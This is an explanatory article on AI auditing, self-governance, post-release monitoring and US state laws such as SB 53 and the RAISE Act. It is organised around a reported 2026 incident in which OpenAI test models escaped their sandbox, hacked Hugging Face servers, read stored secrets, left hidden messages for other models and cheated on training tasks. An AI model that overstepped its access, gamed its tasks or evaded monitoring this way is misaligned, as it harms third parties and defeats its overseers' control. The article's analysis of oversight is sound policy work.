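# AI auditing and self-governance: who should check AI developers, and how systems are monitored after release

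## What auditing, self-governance and monitoring mean

AI auditing means systematically examining an AI developer's systems, records and practices to find out whether its claims are true and its conduct meets a standard. It mostly concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies still do most of their own safety checks. They write their own rules, test their own models and answer to their own boards, which is called self-governance. They also watch how their models behave in use, which is called monitoring. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how much of this work outsiders should do, and which outsiders should do it.

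### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were looking for the answers to the test. In its first public statement OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Together they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging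 Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, that the company did not know which model was behind the attack, and that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked.

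OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Its account of the investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first observation to late May, when an internal team saw a model leaving messages for other models and models reaching the internet without permission. Axios reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the models' activity knocked out an internal service. A security team repaired it, and the tests resumed. Those who led the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. According to media reports relayed in the newsletter post *What happened*, OpenAI had also received warnings that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

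OpenAI had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. In late August, the company estimated that the system's then-current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then, OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident and improving its monitors on this sort of behaviour, so the July version might have done worse.

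The incident raises three questions. Who should have checked that the test environment was secure: OpenAI's staff, an outside auditor or a government body? At what stage should they have checked, given that the model mainly responsible was never going to be released to the public? And who was monitoring the tests while they ran?

### Self-governance, regulation and the arrangements between them

Self-governance means a company's own rules, checks and board oversight, which no outside body can enforce. When an industry does this jointly, it is usually called self-regulation. OpenAI's self-governance is fairly elaborate. It publishes a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It also has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, and in July it promised to present its review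 of the incident to both.

Under self-governance, no one outside a company can force it to keep its commitments. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the July incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. At the time, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had crossed it. OpenAI later paused some training, but only OpenAI could decide what its threshold meant and whether the incident met it.

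Under regulation, a government sets binding rules and can investigate and punish companies that break them. Much of the current debate is about arrangements that mix regulation with self-governance. Companies can make voluntary commitments at a government's request, as they did in the White House accord of September 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* classes that accord as self-regulatory, even though the president laid it out. A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework but let the developer decide what it contains. A government can also license private bodies, which proposals call independent verification organizations, to check developers against safety outcomes it has set. Or it can buy only from companies that have passed an audit. These arrangements differ in who writes the standard, who checks compliance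 and who can impose a penalty, and a scheme can be strict on one of these and lax on the others.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

People in the field use these four words loosely, and a company that says outsiders have "evaluated" its model may be claiming much less than a listener supposes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that distinguish them. The paper argues for outside audits, and some of its 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, but the definitions are useful whether or not one agrees with the proposal.

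- **Evaluation** measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The July test was an evaluation. It consisted of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and it measured how many a model could do.
- **Verification** confirms whether a particular claim is true. OpenAI stated that it ran such tests in "a highly isolated environment"; somebody who tried to confirm this would be verifying it.
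- **Assessment** is the general term for work that includes evaluation, verification or both.
- **Audit** is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party works systematically through an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, in order to give assurance that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both.

The isolation claim also shows why "verified" means little on its own. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment before the incident, but the models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The reliability of a check depends on the time, access and methods behind it, which is why Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, a measure of how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

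After the incident, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one was from the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that their aim was to understand independently how the models had behaved. By the definitions above, this was an outside assessment with inside access. An audit would have examined the company itself more closely, for instance whether its rules for stopping a test were adequate and whether staff had followed them in June.

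An audit can be internal or external. Internal auditors are company staff who report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. A safety team that tests a model its colleagues built is doing self-assessment, not an internal audit, and an internal auditor would examine that team's work too. External auditors come from an outside organisation and usually have access to information that the public does not.

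Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but outsiders have reason to doubt what they report. External auditors are easier to believe, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, they often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. Apollo Research, which set out to be an external auditor, suggests in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that even honest internal auditors may go easy on a project because they do not want colleagues to see them as slowing things down. Apollo also argues for using both kinds of auditor, since two checks that fail for different reasons will miss less than either one.

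### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that others can see what a company does. Accountability also requires the company to answer for what it does. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union that later writers on AI have taken up, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a board. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and its judgement may have consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, turns this into a checklist of five elements, all of which it requires for accountability: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for giving explanations, and implications for the actor.

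In this field, the party held accountable has to be a company or a person. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that too often nobody can question an AI system about its actions, discuss the answers with it or sanction it.

OpenAI's conduct after the July incident shows why transparency does not produce accountability by itself. On August 26 it published a long technical report on the warnings it had missed, and conceded that some of them should have led to an earlier response. The outside investigators published their findings the same day. Anyone could now read a good deal about what had gone wrong, but this gave nobody the power to demand further answers, rule on whether the company had been negligent, or make it do anything. OpenAI wrote its own account and submitted it to its own committees. Its remedies were expensive, and included a hold on its largest planned training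 run of the kind that had preceded the incident, but OpenAI chose them itself. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) had described this pattern three years earlier: when only the developer uses the information, it gives the account, judges it and decides what to do about it, and no outside forum can force a change.

State governments then tried to act as that forum. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded "transparency and accountability" from OpenAI, listing the two separately (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24, California followed around the start of October, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported another from Delaware at the beginning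 of November. A subpoena creates a duty to answer, which publication could not do. The legal standard is an awkward fit, though, because Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, which were not designed for the internal testing of AI models. A subpoena also demands only information, and any consequences would come later.

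OpenAI's disclosures were useful, since without them the states might not have known whom to ask. Accountability also does not always require full publicity. A company can open its records to auditors in confidence, and the public can rely on the auditors' conclusions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) sets two conditions for this. The auditors must have a right to truthful answers, and they must themselves be accountable to the public. An auditor meets neither condition if it sees only what the company chooses to show and nobody examines its own work.

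### Where checks can happen in a model's life

A model's life starts before training, when the developer settles on the data, the computing power and the training methods. Auditors could already do useful work here. Apollo Research proposes that they review these design decisions and the developer's plans for making the model behave as intended. (Apollo counts evaluations as one type of audit, which is a wider use of the word than the one above.)

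During training, developers can evaluate intermediate versions of the model and monitor how it does its practice tasks. The July incident can be traced to this stage. OpenAI found that one model first sent an unauthorised message to others on May 12, in the middle of a training run, and that complex forms of cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. In some cases the training rewarded the cheating. Checking only the finished model would have been too late to stop these behaviours from developing.

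After training, the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders sometimes take part. Brundage and colleagues note that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The tests can themselves be dangerous, as events in July showed, so the test environment needs checking as well as the model.

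Companies then use many models internally, to write code or run experiments, before releasing them to the public or without ever releasing them. Outsiders see least of this stage, called internal deployment, because they have no product to try. Two of Apollo's categories apply here. A deployment audit examines who may use the model and which tools and connections the company has given it. A security audit looks for access the model could get that nobody decided to give it, which was the problem in July. Rules that require checks only for public release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, and Brundage and colleagues accordingly want audits to cover internal use.

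At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Customers and independent researchers can now run their own tests, but they are testing the model together with its instructions, filters and tools. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the hacking test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get. A finding about a model in one set-up may therefore be badly wrong about the same model in another.

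Developers keep changing prompts, tools and filters after release, so the deployed system gradually stops matching the one an auditor examined. This is called configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues warn that it can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions lapse. In practice, this means periodic in-depth audits for things that change slowly, such as a company's management, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. A major release or serious incident also calls for a new review.

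Monitoring at any stage also requires someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI had an alert on June 27, but the people who reviewed it let the test continue. The company has since told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. What Apollo calls a governance audit, which examines how an organisation makes decisions, could check whether such a rule exists and whether people follow it under deadline pressure.

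### Four positions on who should check

Supporters of self-governance argue that developers understand their own systems best, and that internal controls and voluntary commitments can keep up with the technology better than law can. Others want developers to publish their safety plans and governments to be able to verify that the companies carry them out. Brundage and colleagues, among others, want independent experts with access to confidential information to audit every frontier developer. Still others want government examiners to inspect the companies directly, and want legal liability and insurance to make unsafe conduct costly.

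## The case for letting companies govern themselves

Supporters of self-governance argue that frontier developers should write their own rules and run their own checks, and that early government intervention will probably make things worse. They rarely argue that developers need no rules. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) urges AI leaders to find solutions themselves instead of handing the problem to politicians. Others would accept some legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours "light-touch" rules and expects a presidential veto to stop anything heavier.

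### What developers know

A developer has the training data, the model itself, the logs of every test and the staff who ran them. An outsider has to ask for all of this, and may not know what to ask for. President Trump made this point to reporters in September 2026: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The Hugging Face incident gives the argument some support. An OpenAI team was the first to notice models leaving messages for one another, weeks before the break-in, and it is hard to see how a visiting inspector would have noticed sooner.

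Governments also struggle to hire people who could do this work. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body under government supervision, and points out that such a body could use industry money to pay specialists market wages, which government agencies can't do because of salary limits. AI companies already pay those wages.

But the fact that a company knows its own system best is a reason for it to do the checking, not obviously a reason for it to have the final say. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had the knowledge and did not use it. Defenders of self-governance can reply that this was a management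 failure, and that the remedy is an internal team that checks the controls and a board committee that hears about problems directly.

### Speed and unsettled practice

A company can change its safety rules in a day, much faster than a legislature can act. In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without waiting for a hearing or a vote. That same month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and "elusive" consensus had overtaken the recommendations of the House's own AI task force, which were less than two years old. State law has also been unstable. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* observes that a national company has to follow each change.

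Laws could also lock in the wrong practice. Frazier (2026) writes in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that "the textbook for AI Policy 101 does not exist." If a legislature had written a particular hacking test into law in 2024, developers would have to keep running it even after it became too easy for their models, and a company that passed would have complied with the law whatever its newest model could do. The company's own safety team, however, could replace the test with a harder one.

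One argument for self-governance is that strict rules may protect the large companies they were meant to restrain, because compliance has fixed costs. Audits and filings that Google would hardly notice could take up much of a start-up's budget. This argument is stronger against broad AI laws than against rules for frontier developers alone. The proposal in the Washington Examiner piece, for instance, would exclude start-ups that build on someone else's model. Private rules can also favour incumbents, since the incumbents write them.

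People who favor self-governance for its speed tend to overlook that a company able to tighten a rule in a day can loosen it just as quickly.

### What failure already costs a company

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the developers, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, likewise said that "safety is how trust is earned." A customer who gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts has to trust the developer, and will take its business elsewhere if it loses that trust.

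Investors and courts add to the pressure. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that it cannot escape responsibility because the models acted autonomously, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. (Lawsuits have limits as a safeguard, especially against harms too large for any company to pay for.)

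It is unclear how strong this discipline is. Around the time Altman announced the delay, and two months after OpenAI had disclosed its role in the break-in, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors may have judged that OpenAI had fixed the problem, or that the damage was small beside the company's prospects. Either judgement would be reasonable for an investor, who has no financial reason to care about losses that don't reach the company.

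### Competition with China

Trump describes AI development as a race between the United States and China with no "second place". The argument for self-governance that follows from this is that American rules bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so if the rules slow the Americans, China will catch up or take the lead. The dangerous capabilities would then arrive anyway, in the hands of developers over whom the United States has less influence, and the American rules would not have improved safety.

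Critics of self-governance accept much of this. An essay on international AI governance in Fortune (2026) argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies while China, or another major AI power, has made no comparable commitment, and concludes that countries need an agreement. Trump drew the opposite conclusion. After the US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, he said he did not want to cooperate much further, "because we're leading".

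The argument is strongest against rules that cause long delays, such as a long pause in training, and much weaker against a requirement to let somebody read the logs while training continues. Trump also says the United States leads "by a lot". If he is right, American developers could accept some delay and still be ahead.

### How a safety framework works

Self-governance depends on written rules, and for a frontier developer the most important are in its safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, but each relies on an if-then promise. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a threshold, and chooses tests for whether a model has reached it. The company then commits to having a safeguard in place if a model has reached the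 threshold, or if the company cannot tell.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example of this mechanism. Under the policy in force at the time, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes one of the tests, a trial in which volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use the model with its safeguards removed. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that the added risk would be acceptable at a multiple of 2.8 or less and significant at a multiple of 5.

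By that estimate the model had passed, but the result was close to the limit and the margin of error was wide, at 13 percentage points either way for each group. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards anyway. It added classifiers, which are smaller models that screen conversations and block dangerous biological and chemical content. It also tightened security against theft of the model, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold it.

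This is self-governance working as its supporters hope. Anthropic's staff knew enough to distrust their own number and acted without waiting for permission. However, Anthropic had also chosen the threshold, the test and the acceptable multiple, and it alone decided what counted as too close. A company in a greater hurry could have treated 2.5 as a pass without breaking any rule. The Fortune essay calls such frameworks "serious efforts" whose shared limitation is that they are internal. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, whose own AGI Safety Council reviews the framework's implementation. Companies have also kept such promises unevenly.

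### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, presents a theory of why a government might want firms to write their own safety plans. People on several sides of the AI debate can draw on it.

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three points at which a regulator can intervene. It can tell a firm what equipment or methods to use. It can limit results, such as the amount of a pollutant a factory releases, and let the firm decide how to meet the limit. Or it can intervene at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them. They call this last approach management-based regulation, and argue that it suits industries where firms differ too much for one method to work for all of them and where regulators cannot easily measure the results.

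In food safety, for example, an inspector cannot test every fish fillet for bacteria, and a cannery has different hazards from a smokehouse. US rules therefore require seafood processors to list their own hazards, find the steps at which they can control each one, set limits for those steps, monitor them and keep records. A smokehouse might set a minimum temperature, log the temperature through the day and throw out any batch that falls short.

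Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for letting companies govern themselves. Developers' models and security arrangements differ, and the harms that people fear most are rare or have never happened, so a regulator cannot count them. A developer's safety framework also resembles a smokehouse's food safety plan, since both include a limit, a measurement and a required response.

The law requires a seafood processor to have a plan. Officials can read its records, and the government can act against it if it has no plan or ignores its plan. Under pure self-governance, by contrast, an AI developer can write a vague plan, change it or drop it without legal penalty.

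The evidence for management-based regulation comes from cases where the law required it. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied about 31,000 US manufacturing plants at a time when 14 states required plants to plan for less pollution. Plants under those rules cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. Since the states did not dictate what the plans contained, this supports the idea that firms can write useful plans for themselves, but it is not evidence that they would plan as well if nobody required it. Toxic releases are also fairly easy to measure, so Bennear could check whether the plans had worked. With AI it would be harder to tell whether a well-written plan was any good, and Coglianese and Lazer themselves caution that regulators may find it unclear what good management is.

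### The White House accord

The most prominent act of self-governance so far is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (part of SpaceX). Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles. They start from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

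Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
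3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord created no new legal requirements or penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. At least two signatories expect more to follow: Zuckerberg told reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," and Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who did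 not sign, sounded more satisfied with the accord and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord had no deadlines at first. Those came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, in the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets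 deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. A company can satisfy the third layer with an "evaluator", who may do much less than an auditor. The outsider also checks whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. In July, OpenAI's system for checking models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the break-in. If OpenAI had never intended it to run there, an outsider could have confirmed that everything was operating as intended. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even Londono (2026),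 who calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

### When others bear the harm

The main objection to self-governance is that companies have too little incentive to be careful, because they bear only part of the harm they cause. In July, for example, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" can reduce the risk. The race discourages caution because, according to the Fortune essay, a company that slows down when a rival does not "has simply lost ground".

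Defenders reply that each company has a reason to watch the others, because if one developer's model causes a disaster, customers may distrust all of them and Congress may regulate all of them. This is presumably what Trump meant when he said, "They're really going to be policing each other." The companies can also act together, so that if six of them adopt the same checks by the same date, none loses ground to the others. Huang described the developers as "moving together as one". In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent version, a US-led standards body for testing frontier models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

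Acting together addresses the concern about losing ground, at least among the companies that join. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, so defenders of self-governance who cite competition with China still face that problem. The agreement is also fragile because each signatory would gain by doing slightly less than the rest, and the others have no power under the accord to fine or expel a company that does.

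Hassabis's model was FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA has power over its members, but it is not purely self-governance. As an article in Lawfare explains, an industry under this system writes binding rules for itself, but the government must approve them and can change them. The results can still be lenient. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis of FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to none, although the analysts counted at least 13 that deserved it. The analysts work for a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, so they may be inclined to find fault. But FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI equivalent might begin with only a handful, each important to its budget and hard to discipline.

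The reply is therefore strongest when it allows a role for outside authority. Companies can restrain themselves together if each trusts that the others will be held to the agreement, and an outside authority is one way to provide that trust. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the accord, and their chief executives have both called for regulation.

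## The case for published safety plans that governments can check

A law can let developers write their own safety plans but require them to publish the plans, follow them and tell the truth about them. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". It is a form of management-based regulation, like the US food safety rules for seafood processors. California adopted the approach in 2025. New York and Illinois have since followed, and Illinois also requires audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points to "signs of an emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks.

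### The evidence dilemma

The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Gavin Newsom convened. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a rule written today may entrench a policy that does not work. But if governments wait until they know more, they may expose people to serious harm.

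Newsom faced this choice in 2024, when the legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have made developers assess their models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state agency to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes the veto message as emphasising the evidence dilemma, though Newsom also wrote in it that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

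Mandatory disclosure lets governments act early without committing to a particular safeguard. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own tests and controls but requires them to disclose what they do and the evidence behind it. Suppose one company runs its hacking tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, while another relies on software to block access. In 2025, a legislature could only have guessed which arrangement was better. After a few years of disclosures and incident reports, it could see which had failed and require the other.

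This argument appeals to people who otherwise disagree about regulation. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers California's law to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. They may not agree on what should come next. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the California law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they expect the state to do more about outside evaluation, incident reporting and AI that automates its own development. (One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives companies' disclosures, and another has joined Anthropic.)

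The approach depends on useful evidence appearing before a disaster, and on someone acting on it. The Hugging Face incident is encouraging on the first point, since there were weeks of warning signs and the damage was limited. But the early signs stayed inside OpenAI, so legislators could not learn from them.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A start-up could therefore train a model as large as Google's and be exempt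 from most of them until its revenue passed that threshold.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which the final text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Act does not cover biased hiring or bad medical advice, however common they are.

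A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model from theft, and who inside the company makes sure all this happens. It must also cover dangers from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. The company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the Act does not require an audit.

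The company must review the framework every year. It can still weaken its rules, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, roughly a system card. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them.

Some information goes to the state instead of the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers also report "critical safety incidents" to that office, usually within 15 days.

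The whistleblower rules are meant to reveal what companies omit. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the authorities or a manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer who works on training and sees a model leaving messages for other models might not qualify. General California law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

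The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a forbidden statement, and up to the same amount for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the attorney general enforces these penalties. A single maximum fine would be less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation, and the bad publicity would probably hurt the company more.

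### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought it much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law now uses California's revenue test, and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million in the original bill to $3 million, which is still three times California's limit.

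The bigger difference is that New York is creating an office to run the system inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The amended Act gives the department broad authority to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

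The power to write rules affects both sides of the evidence dilemma. If disclosures showed that one kind of test was worthless, New York's regulator might be able to respond with a new rule, while California would probably need a new law. But the regulator could also make a premature rule more easily.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the Act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California's new AI law* (2026). The attorney general's office would say only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws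 of our state".

The Act largely failed to cover a harder case, the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough for SB 53's reporting requirement. Part of the reason is that the Act counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, said Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI itself asked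 for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

California then turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had already subpoenaed OpenAI, sued the company on November 16. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. (The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.)

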